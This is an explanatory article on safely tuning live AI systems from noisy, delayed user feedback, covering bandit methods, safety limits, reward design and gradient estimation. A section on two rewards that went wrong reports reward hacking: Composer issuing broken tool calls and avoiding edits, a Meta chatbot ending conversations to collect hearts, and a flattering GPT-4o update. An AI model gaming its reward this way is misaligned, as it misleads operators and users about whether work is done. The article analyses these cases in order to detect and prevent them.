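# Safe online tuning of deployed AI systems from noisy and delayed feedback

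## What it means to tune a live system

Online tuning means adjusting a *live system*, an AI system that real people are using at the time, based on the results of that use. A developer releases a coding assistant, a recommender or a support chatbot, watches which outputs users accept, rate badly or report as broken, and changes the system accordingly, sometimes several times a day. A *tunable parameter* is any quantity the operator may change, from a single number in a settings file to all of a model's weights.

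In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published a method for finding the right value of a quantity when every measurement carries random error. A year later Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz adapted the idea to finding a maximum. Both methods let the experimenter measure at any value. A company tuning a live system has less freedom, because some settings lose money, annoy users or put faulty code into their products, and the company does not know beforehand which ones will.

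### A running example

Consider a coding assistant that predicts the chance that the programmer will accept each suggestion it could make. It shows a suggestion only when that chance exceeds a threshold, which is its only tunable parameter. The assistant and its figures are invented, but real assistants work similarly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) mentions a 15% cut-off that an outside analyst found in GitHub Copilot.

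| Quantity | Value | Does the operator know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in use | 0.30 | Yes |
| Sessions per day | 10,000 | Yes |
| Objective: share of sessions whose suggested code is still in place after 24 hours | 60% | Yes, from past use |
| Effect of lowering the threshold by 0.05 | +1 percentage point (a slope of −0.2) | No |
| Share of sessions with a faulty accepted suggestion | 1.2%, rising as the threshold falls | The level, but not how fast it rises |
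| Limit on that share | 2% | Yes |
| Average wait for a fault report | 24 hours | Yes |

Lowering the threshold, at least a little, would benefit the operator but also cause more faults. The problem is hard because the operator has to discover both effects by testing on real programmers.

### The tuning loop

Tuning is a loop. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) divides it into exploring, logging, learning and deploying, though six steps show the work more clearly.

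1. **Serve a setting.** Most sessions get the threshold of 0.30, and a random few get a slightly different one.
2. **Log what happened.** Agarwal and colleagues record the situation, the action, the result and the probability with which the system chose that action. The probability lets the operator correct later for the fact that some actions got far more traffic than others. Logs go wrong easily. On the news site MSN, editors sometimes lock an article in place, and a typical system then records the editors' choice instead of the algorithm's.
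3. **Wait for results.** Good and bad news may travel at different speeds. Quick clicks on "clickbait" can make it look better than it is while slower responses are still on their way, so Agarwal and colleagues hold every record for the same fixed period before learning from any.
4. **Estimate an improvement.** From the results, the operator works out which way to move the parameter and how far.
5. **Check it.** The proposed setting has to pass tests before it reaches everyone.
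6. **Update.** The new setting goes live and begins to produce the data for the next turn. Results still arriving from the old setting are now *stale data*: feedback produced by an earlier version of the system than the one being updated.

The loop can run fast. At the coding company Cursor, one full turn takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

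Training on a fixed dataset has the same estimating and checking steps, but a bad trial there harms nobody and wastes only computing time. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) draw the same contrast with simulated training, where data is almost unlimited and poor actions have no consequences. On a real system, they write, exploratory actions "do not come for free", and the learner has to behave acceptably the whole time it is learning. Live tuning is worth this difficulty because users are hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues, for example, can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but they can't reproduce the programmer's behavior.

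Because each trial can cause losses, tuning a live system should also aim to limit losses along the way. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, gives the example of a shop learning what price to charge. Every price it tries on a customer earns or loses real money, so the shop should aim for a low total loss over all customers, not just a good price at the end. A method that keeps the total loss low can also find a good final setting, but finding a good final setting does not guarantee a low total loss, because many of the earlier trials may have been ruinous.

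### Objective, noise and partial sight

The *objective* is the quantity the tuning tries to raise. Write it as $f(x)$, where $x$ is the parameter. In the example $f(0.30) = 0.60$, and nearby $f(x) \approx 0.60 - 0.2\,(x - 0.30)$. The operator never sees $f$ itself, only measurements

$$Y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the setting in round $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is *noise*, the part of the result due to chance. The usual assumption is that the noise averages zero whatever came before and that extreme values are very rare. Honest sampling error fits that description. A group of users who coordinate their ratings does not.

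Even purely random noise is large compared with the effects that matter. If sessions are independent, a day's kept share at a constant threshold has a standard deviation of about half a point. If the operator splits a day evenly between thresholds of 0.30 and 0.25, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about one point. That is as large as the true gain, so one day of data can't reliably show which threshold is better.

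The feedback is also incomplete, because operators see results only for the setting they tried. This is called *bandit feedback*, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who learns only about the lever just pulled. At a threshold of 0.30, users never see suggestions scored between 0.25 and 0.30, so the logs contain no responses to them. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would add those suggestions, but more traffic at 0.30 won't show how users would respond to them.

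A *confidence bound* is an upper or lower limit on an unknown quantity that holds with a stated probability. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, use bounds of the form

$$|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K n^3/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the average of $n$ measurements at setting $x$, $K$ is the number of alternatives and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. The $K$ and $n^3$ are there because the bound must hold for every alternative and at every moment at once: an operator who looks after each new result has many chances to be fooled. That protection is expensive. A textbook 95% interval for one day of the assistant's traffic is about one point either way. The formula above, with one alternative and adjusted to yes-or-no outcomes, gives about four. Wu and colleagues also offer a tighter version, but a bound that survives constant checking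 will always be wider than one meant for a single look.

Many guarantees need the objective to have a simple shape as well. A loss $\ell$ is *convex* if, for any two settings $x$ and $y$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ell(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \le \lambda\,\ell(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(y) .$$

Its graph then has no false valleys, so a setting that no small change can improve is the best possible. The same holds for an objective to be raised if its graph has this shape upside down. The assistant's kept share is not guaranteed to have such a shape over the whole range of thresholds. Lattimore concedes that many practical problems are not convex, but finds it somewhat reassuring how well ordinary gradient methods work on them anyway.

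### Delay and backlog

*Feedback delay* is the number of updates or decisions made between an action and the arrival of its result. It is counted this way instead of in hours because the important quantity is how much the system did before the result arrived. For the assistant, a 24-hour wait is a delay of about 10,000 sessions. If the operator changes the threshold every hour, the same wait is a delay of 24 updates.

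The *backlog* is the number of past actions whose results have not yet arrived. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, write $d_t$ for the delay of decision $t$ and define its backlog as

$$\sigma_t = |\{s < t : s + d_s \ge t\}| ,$$

the count of earlier decisions still waiting when decision $t$ falls due. They prove that delays and backlogs add up to the same total over a run. In their five-round illustration the delays are 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 and the backlogs 0, 1, 2, 2, 1; both sum to six. The largest values can still be far apart. If the first result goes missing until the end of a long run and all the others arrive at once, the maximum delay is enormous while the backlog never exceeds one. A method whose losses depend on the backlog would hardly notice.

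With the assistant, however, every session has to wait. Its backlog is around 10,000 sessions, and in about 120 of them a programmer has accepted faulty code that nobody has yet reported.

### Regret and the baseline

*Regret* is the total loss compared with having used the best fixed choice from the start:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big( f(x^*) - f(x_t) \big) ,$$

with $x^*$ the best setting, or the best permitted one where there are limits. Suppose that $x^*$ were 0.25. Each day at 0.30 would then add 100 sessions of regret (one point of 10,000), and a day spent trying 0.35 would add 200. Some regret is unavoidable, because nobody knows $x^*$ at the outset. What theorists ask is that it grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

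Regret measures the system against an ideal that the operator has never seen. The *baseline* is the trusted setting or policy already in use, here the threshold of 0.30, so the business would notice losses against it. Wu and colleagues describe the manager of a fictional company who wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below current revenue at any point. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem because exploring may cost too much, but the site can't improve without it.

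### What exactly a limit limits

A *safety constraint* is a limit on a harm or cost measure that tuning must respect. Let $c(x)$ be the expected cost of the setting $x$, and $\tau$ the limit. A *cumulative constraint* applies to the running total, $\sum_{t \le n} c(x_t) \le \tau n$, so rounds below the limit can offset rounds above it. A *per-round constraint* requires $c(x_t) \le \tau$ in every round.

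A cumulative limit on harm can allow choices that a per-round limit forbids. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, consider two options, one with reward 1/2 and no risk, the other with reward 1 and certain harm. If the cumulative limit allows harm in at most 10% of 1,000 rounds, the best plan is to use the harmful option 100 times. A per-round limit rules that option out altogether. They point out that in a drug trial, it does no good to alternate between useless placebos and effective but harmful doses. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe this kind of alternation as "banking" safety in order to "spend" it later.

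The coding assistant could do this too. A fault rate of 1.2% for twenty days and 3.6% for the next ten averages 2%, but on each of those ten days 360 sessions would end with faulty code in somebody's project. Averaging is reasonable for revenue, because a surplus on one day can cover a shortfall on another. Faults affect different people, so the example treats its 2% limit as a per-round constraint on every threshold served.

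A limit can average over situations or random choices, as well as over time. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) deals with limits that must hold in each situation separately, because a limit on the population average lets slack in one situation hide a violation in another. If a tenth of the assistant's sessions used a rare programming language and had a fault rate of 6%, the overall rate could still be 1.2%. Chen and colleagues object to an earlier per-round rule because it limited only the average over the system's random choices, so the system could still pick the harmful option regularly.

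There remains the question of luck. A limit on *expected* cost concerns the true average, whereas a limit on *realised* cost concerns what actually happens. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, adopt the stricter requirement

$$P(C_t \le \tau) \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

where $C_t$ is the cost that really occurs in round $t$. They have in mind cases such as drug doses, where a larger dose raises both the average side effect and its spread. Take a day as the round in the running example. A threshold with a true fault rate of 1.9% meets the expected limit, but chance alone would push the day's count above 2% on a little over a fifth of days. To stay within 2% on 95% of days, the true rate would have to be just under 1.8%. This probability is separate from the operator's uncertainty about the true rate, and Dragazis and Pacchiano keep the two apart: more data shrinks the uncertainty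 and does nothing about the luck. The example's limit applies to the expected rate.

### Why most safe methods start from a safe setting

According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the fundamental obstacle to safe exploration is learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them. The common way to avoid part of this problem is to assume that the operator starts with one setting already known to be safe. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" for their problem, since the limit applies from the first round, when there is no data. They suggest a company's current strategy as the natural candidate.

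For the assistant, that means a setting of 0.30. A month of ordinary service provides 300,000 sessions, enough to estimate the reported fault rate of 1.2% to within about 0.04 percentage points. That estimate leaves out unreported faults, and if programmers repair half the faults they find without reporting them, the setting is not safe.

The safe setting's known cost must be far enough below the limit to leave room for exploration. This gap, called the *safety margin*, is 0.8 percentage points here. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a regret bound in which the extra regret due to the safety constraint grows with the ratio $(1 - r_0)/(\tau - c_0)$, where $r_0$ and $c_0$ are the reward and cost of the safe setting. For the assistant, the ratio is $0.40/0.008 = 50$. If its fault rate were already 1.9%, the ratio would be 400.

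An operator who knows of no safe setting can still get a weaker guarantee. Gangrade and Saligrama distinguish hard enforcement, which allows no violations and is achievable only with a known safe action, from soft enforcement, which doesn't require a known safe action but guarantees only that total violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Soft enforcement is reasonable when violations cause mild harm, but a poor choice when a single violation would be a disaster.

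Some problems include a setting that is known to be safe without any past data. In the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, a dose of zero has no effect and therefore no side effects. The assistant's equivalent is a threshold of 1.0, at which it shows no suggestions, so no one can accept a faulty one. But a zero dose also yields no information, and Dragazis and Pacchiano exclude those rounds from their estimates. The operator would have to lower the threshold from 1.0 to learn anything, with far less evidence about nearby settings than about those around 0.30.

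The starting point can also determine where the search ends. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that when a method widens a safe region step by step, it converges to the best setting it can reach from the initial region through safe steps. It will not find a better threshold that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones.

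## Choosing the objective and the feedback signals

The operator has to decide what counts as an improvement before the first trial. A live system produces raw events. In a coding assistant, for example, a suggestion appears, and the programmer accepts it, rewrites half of it, complains, or comes back the next week. The *reward* is a number the operator computes from these events for each interaction, and the objective is the average reward. Nearly every reward is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as whether the code was useful.

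A coding assistant session scores 1 if the suggested code is still in place after 24 hours and 0 otherwise, including when the assistant showed nothing. Suppose programmers accept a suggestion in 7,500 of a day's 10,000 sessions and keep the code in 6,000. The kept share is 60%, but an operator who counted only the sessions with an acceptance would report 80%. If raising the threshold to 0.35 lowers those counts to 7,200 and 5,900, the kept share falls to 59% while the operator's figure rises to 82%, because it leaves out the sessions that no longer have an acceptance.

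Real metrics can move in the same way. GitHub ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to an old or a new version, on a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The November 2025 release raised the acceptance rate by 26.5% and showed suggestions 24.5% less often. If the acceptance rate is per suggestion shown, programmers accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions overall (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955). The release may still be an improvement, since developers had complained of too many suggestions and the rate at which they hid them fell by 25.6%, but the acceptance rate alone can't show whether it is.

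### What each signal leaves out

| Signal | Who supplies it | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (thumbs, hearts) | A small minority, often at the end of a conversation | Seconds to minutes | Most interactions, and serious faults that users try to report elsewhere |
| Acceptances | Anyone who sees a suggestion | Seconds | What happens to the code next, and suggestions never shown |
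| Edits kept | Anyone who accepts one | After a fixed wait, 24 hours in the example | Faults nobody has noticed, and useful drafts that the programmer rewrote |
| Follow-up complaints | Users who stay and write again | Minutes to an hour or so | Users who give up silently |
| Later outcomes (fault reports, return visits) | Users who find a fault and report it, or who come back | A day to several weeks | Which output caused the result |

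Ratings are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports heart reactions on about 0.1% of messages on Meta's AI chatbot, mostly in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing. At that rate, the coding assistant would collect about ten hearts a day, give or take three. Han and colleagues compared chatbot versions on a million prompts each, and a 9.7% rise in hearts was still barely statistically significant (p = 0.034). The coding assistant would need 200 days to receive the two million prompts for a comparison of two versions at that scale.

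People also tend to give ratings at particular moments. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings well by recognising the topic, without judging quality. Nie and colleagues therefore used predicted thumbs only to help select training examples, and did not train the chat model directly to raise them.

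An operator can try to fill gaps in explicit feedback with behaviour that users don't intend as feedback. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid workers reading chatbot answers. With these traces, a model correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone and 50% by guessing. But some workers barely read the answers, and part of the mouse signal came from having to scroll through long answers, so a new page layout could change that signal.

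Acceptances of code suggestions are plentiful and fast, and they track how productive programmers feel. But according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot aimed to maximise the acceptance rate, which can favour lots of short, simple suggestions. GitHub also began counting the characters that programmers accept and then keep. An early version trained by reinforcement learning (which makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely) instead produced long completions padded with comments, so GitHub penalised needless comments.

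Whether users keep the assistant's code is better evidence of its quality than whether they press a key to accept it, but it doesn't reveal hidden faults. Much of the faulty code is still in place and unreported when the operator scores the session, so it earns a full reward.

Later outcomes come closest to what the operator cares about, but they are hard to trace to one output. Han and colleagues found that a user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation across users, so it can't be used to identify which reply brought anyone back. Han and colleagues warn that signals as slow as retention are much harder to predict from individual responses.

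Records of finished work have gaps too. GitHub first trained its edit predictor on pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. Pull requests show the final code but not the abandoned attempts or the order of edits, and they contain almost no examples where the right choice was to make no edit. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and performed worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub then replaced the data with recordings of volunteers' editing sessions.

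### What to log

Later steps need more than the reward. For each interaction the operator should record:

- the exact version served, including the threshold, so that stale data can be recognised;
- the time of every event, including when the suggestion appeared, to tell "no" from "not yet";
- the probability with which the system chose its action, written down at the moment of choice;
- the suggestions it held back, with their scores;
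- the reason for any missing outcome, such as a pending result, a departed user or a system error.

Recomputing an action's probability afterwards is risky. A language model's action is a string of *tokens* (word fragments), each with its own probability. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explain that the same model can give different probabilities on the serving and training machines, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they are added. The error grows in models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny discrepancy can change which expert is used, and training then adjusts a part of the model that had no role in the answer. One remedy is to log which experts the serving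 system used.

### How Cursor tunes Composer

Composer, Cursor's own coding model, works as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor tunes it from production use, a method they call real-time reinforcement learning. Cursor had first applied the method to its autocomplete model, Tab. With Composer, Cursor tunes all of the model's weights.

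Cursor begins each five-hour cycle by collecting billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs the updated model through test suites, including its own CursorBench. If it finds no significant regression, it deploys the new version. Users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so Cursor can train almost entirely on feedback about the version it is updating. Jackson and colleagues write that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

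Even with fresh data, Cursor needs large batches to detect progress despite the noise. Dzhulgakov's account suggests why. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the trainer compares the attempts with each other, so the difficulty of the task cancels out. A real programmer makes each request once, so a low reward may come from a poor answer, a hard task or an irritable user. The operator can separate these causes only by averaging over many interactions, and halving the noise takes four times as many interactions.

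Cassano also says that the method leaves expensive hardware idle for long periods and can't build a model from scratch, since people won't use a bad one. Cursor therefore teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation first.

An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
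| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three improved, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, error margins or starting rates. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, the reward could not be discussed beyond Cassano's remark that it draws on signs that a user was happy or sad with an output. A relative gain of 2.28% on the coding assistant's 60% would be 1.4 percentage points. Its operator would have to split two full days of traffic evenly before a gain of that size reached twice its standard error, so a company with that much traffic could not confirm each five-hour update separately.

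### Two rewards that went wrong

Composer acts by issuing *tool calls*, which are structured commands to do things like read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so an invalid call never brought a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

A simplified model shows why. Let a success earn +1 and a failure −1, and let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. The attempt then earns on average

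$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 .$$

A common form of reinforcement learning compares each reward $R$ with the recent average $\bar R$ and makes the output more or less likely in proportion to $R - \bar R$. A discarded example changes nothing, exactly as if its reward had been average. On a hard task with $p = 0.2$, honest attempts average −0.6. If the average over all tasks is 0.3, training keeps making honest attempts at this task less likely. The lost probability must go to other outputs, and training never makes broken calls less likely because it discards them.

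Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the simplified model, each broken call now earns −1, so any honest attempt with some chance of success does better. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor noticed the problem.

In the second, subtler failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from its edits, so it incurred no penalty for code it didn't write. If a question scores zero, asking one has a higher expected reward than editing whenever $p$ is below one half. Sometimes a question is the right response, and under this simple rule Composer would stop shifting from edits to questions once the remaining edits were more likely to succeed than to fail.

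In Cursor's case the incentive never reversed, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if left unchecked. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function but don't describe it. One rule that leaves questions out of the data and compares edits only with other edits would have this effect. Suppose three tasks have success chances of 90%, 70% and 40%, and their edits earn 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, with a mean of 0.33. The hardest task is below the mean, so questions replace its edits. The mean of the remaining edits is then 0.6, which puts the 70% task below the mean too.

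Cursor caught the decline by monitoring the percentage of responses with edits, and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

Staying silent is the coding assistant's equivalent of asking a question. Under its present rule, silence scores 0 and a suggestion scores 0 or 1, so silence never scores higher. If the operator changed the rule to +1 for an accepted suggestion and −1 for a rejected one, silence would score higher on average whenever rejection was more likely than acceptance. Tuning would then raise the threshold towards 0.50, and programmers would lose thousands of suggestions they now find useful.

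### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Both failures are cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues concede that the risk is greater in live training, where a model can exploit any weak point between the user's screen and the reward calculation. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. This argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want.

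That condition matters most. Users who encountered Composer's broken tool calls were probably annoyed, but Cursor's data pipeline discarded the evidence. In the second case, a chart of editing rates revealed the problem, rather than a fall in the reward.

Han and colleagues trained a model to predict when users would react to a Meta chatbot's response with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta saw in live use. The researchers then trained two new versions partly to raise the predicted hearts. With a low weight on hearts, real users gave 9.7% more of them, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0%. With a higher weight, users gave 28% more hearts, and the share rose to 2.8%. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations. The version with the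 higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The results of the live test looked like a success, and the researchers found the hack by examining the responses.

Another Meta failure did show up in live use. The reward model gave the twelfth version of the chat characters an unusually high win rate of 70.7% over the previous version on user traffic, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two rates, as a warning.

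Cursor's argument therefore holds for operators who track a measure that the reward leaves out. Meta measured usage separately from the reward model and caught the problem with the twelfth version. Operators could not use heart counts to detect reward hacking by a chatbot trained to collect hearts. Users may even like the hacked behavior, as with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI traced partly to a reward based on thumbs ratings.

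### Asking users directly

Written complaints can be an independent check of this sort, if users can find and understand the form. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, worked with eBay to study such forms. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 8 of which had no feedback tool. They then had 24 eBay specialists each assess three products, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype form on imagined problems.

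All users noticed thumbs icons placed below an output, but some thought they were rating that output and others thought they were rating the whole feature. Users who encountered a potentially harmful output or a technical fault often ignored the thumbs and looked through the menus for a way to report it, so a count of thumbs-down will tend to miss the worst cases. Some products asked for both praise and complaints on the web but only complaints on phones. If an operator pooled the two, the measured approval rate would fall whenever more people used their phones.

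Frik and colleagues recommend high-contrast thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to the output, followed by six to eight preset reasons and a text box, all optional. People who think they must explain a rating may leave without giving one. The form should be the same on every device, with a separate "Report a problem" route for serious matters. They would drop or reword presets that nobody uses, except those for harm and bias, because even rare reports of these are important.

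The evidence for these details is thin. The 13 testers were Americans aged 36 to 70, all the specialists worked for eBay, and eBay funded the project, employed two of the four authors and reviewed the manuscript. The study tested whether people understood a form, not whether the answers improve a model.

### Checks before optimising a signal

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were numerous enough in total, went with long-term use and had a clear meaning. Those are sensible criteria, but hearts met them and still taught a chatbot to say goodbye. A few further checks are cheap compared with a bad update:

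- Work out by hand what the system would earn by staying silent, asking a question, crashing or flattering the user. If any of these beats an honest attempt at a hard task, change the rule.
- Count missing outcomes separately for each setting. If 2% of sessions lack a result at a threshold of 0.30 and 5% at 0.25, the remaining sessions are not a fair comparison.
- Test the signal on cases where several people agree. When Nie and colleagues used one reviewer's label per case, training seemed to add almost nothing to their main reward model's accuracy, which stayed between 59% and 60%. On cases where three reviewers agreed, it rose from 67% to 71%.
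- Compare the signal's past movements with the results of earlier releases. A good match shows that the signal worked before anyone optimised it, so repeat the comparison after each round of tuning.
- Keep at least one measure out of the reward, and decide in advance how far it may move before tuning stops. The coding assistant has two good candidates: its fault rate, and the share of sessions in which it shows any suggestion at all.

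## Estimating a gradient by changing the parameters

An objective's *gradient* is the list of its slopes, one for each tunable parameter. An operator who knew the gradient could raise the objective by repeating a small step in its direction,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient or an estimate of it, and $\eta$ is a small positive number called the step size. Developers who train a model on a fixed dataset can calculate the gradient, because they have a formula for the error on every example. Nobody has a formula for whether a programmer will keep a piece of code. The operator of the coding assistant therefore has to estimate the slope of the kept share, which is −0.2, from *perturbations*: small deliberate changes to a parameter, made to learn their effect.

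### Finite differences

The method that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1952 tries a value on each side of the present setting. For parameter number $i$, the estimate is

$$g_i = \frac{Y(x + h e_i) - Y(x - h e_i)}{2h} ,$$

where $Y(\cdot)$ is the measured objective at a setting, $h$ is the size of the perturbation, and $e_i$ changes parameter $i$ by one unit and leaves the others alone. With $d$ parameters, one estimate of the whole gradient takes $2d$ measurements.

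The assistant has one parameter, so two measurements are enough. With $h = 0.05$, the operator serves half of a day's sessions at a threshold of 0.35 and the other half at 0.25. The true kept shares are 59% and 61%, so the slope estimate averages $(0.59 - 0.61)/0.10 = -0.2$. The difference between the two halves has a standard error of about one percentage point, as before, and dividing by 0.10 gives the slope estimate a standard deviation of about 0.1. One day's estimate has the right sign about 98% of the time, but it could easily fall anywhere between −0.4 and 0.

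### Changing all parameters at once

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall set out in 1992, needs two measurements per step however many parameters there are. Each step goes as follows:

1. Flip a coin for each parameter to get a list of signs, $\Delta_i = +1$ or $-1$.
2. Measure the objective at $x + h\Delta$ and at $x - h\Delta$.
3. Estimate every slope from the same two measurements:
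$$g_i = \frac{Y(x + h\Delta) - Y(x - h\Delta)}{2h\,\Delta_i} .$$
4. Take a step, then draw new signs.

Suppose a system has two parameters with slopes of 3 and 1. If the two random perturbations have the same sign, the gradient estimate is (4, 4). If they have opposite signs, it is (2, −2). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient, (3, 1). Each parameter's estimate includes an error from the other parameters' slopes, and these errors cancel over many steps because the signs are random. Under suitable conditions, including a smooth objective and gradually shrinking steps and perturbations, SPSA needs about as many steps as finite differences and so about $d$ times fewer measurements.

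On a live system, part of this saving comes from changing the system more in each trial. Changing 100 parameters by $h$ each moves the system ten times as far as changing one. If the operator can only risk the shorter distance, each change has to be ten times smaller, and the measurement noise in the estimated slopes becomes ten times larger. For the same amount of traffic, SPSA is then at least as noisy as finite differences.

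### A gradient from one measurement

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, consider a company that decides every week how much to spend on each of $d$ advertising channels. At the end of the week it learns only its total profit. The economy may be different next week, so the company never gets a second measurement of the same objective. Their *one-point estimator* uses just one:

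$$g = \frac{d}{h}\, Y(x + hu)\, u ,$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, with all directions equally likely.

A single measurement can't reveal a slope, but the estimates are right on average. With one parameter, $u$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average estimate is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{f(x+h)}{h} - \frac12\cdot\frac{f(x-h)}{h} = \frac{f(x+h) - f(x-h)}{2h} .$$

This is exactly the slope of a *smoothed* objective, which replaces each value of $f$ with the average over all settings within $h$:

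$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{2h}\int_{-h}^{h} f(x+v)\,dv .$$

This is because sliding the window slightly to the right adds values near $x+h$ to the integral and removes values near $x-h$, so the integral changes at the rate $f(x+h) - f(x-h)$.

With $d$ parameters, the window becomes a ball of radius $h$. Moving the ball adds values at its front surface and removes values at its back, so the gradient of the integral over the ball equals the integral of $f$ times the outward direction over the surface. The first quantity is the ball's volume times $\nabla\hat f(x)$, and the second is its surface area times the average of $f(x+hu)\,u$. The ratio of volume to area is $h/d$. Therefore

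$$\nabla \hat f(x) = \frac{d}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+hu)\,u\big] .$$

The result holds even where $f$ has no gradient. For example, the share of the assistant's suggestions that are kept could jump at a threshold where many suggestions have the same score, and the smoothed version would still have a gradient there.

The individual estimates are very noisy, though. Suppose the assistant's operator picks 0.35 or 0.25 at random each morning and serves it all day. A day at 0.35 gives an estimate of about $0.59/0.05 = 11.8$, and a day at 0.25 gives about −12.2. The average is −0.2, as it should be, but the standard deviation is about 12. The operator would need about 40 years of daily estimates to match the precision of one day of split traffic.

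### Subtracting a reference value

Almost all of that 12 comes from the level of the objective, 0.60, which has nothing to do with its slope. Because $u$ averages zero, the operator can subtract any number $b$ that doesn't depend on $u$, and the estimate will still be right on average:

$$g = \frac{d}{h}\,\big(Y(x + hu) - b\big)\,u .$$

The *two-point estimator* uses a second measurement at the unperturbed setting, $b = Y(x)$. Another version measures at opposite points,

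$$g = \frac{d}{2h}\,\big(Y(x + hu) - Y(x - hu)\big)\,u ,$$

which for a single parameter is the finite difference again.

*Residual feedback* subtracts the previous measurement, which the operator already has. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *A New One-Point Residual-Feedback Oracle For Black-Box Learning and Control*, proposed it for a fixed objective. In each round the operator draws a fresh direction $u_t$, serves the setting $x_t + hu_t$, measures $Y_t$ and calculates

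$$g_t = \frac{d}{h}\,(Y_t - Y_{t-1})\,u_t .$$

Each entry of $u_t$ is drawn from a normal distribution, so the factor $d$ disappears. The steps between rounds have to be small compared with $h$, or the last update will add too much noise to the next estimate.

For the assistant, the estimate averages 0 when two consecutive days use the same threshold and −0.4 when they use different ones. This difference alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.2, and sampling noise raises it to about 0.25.

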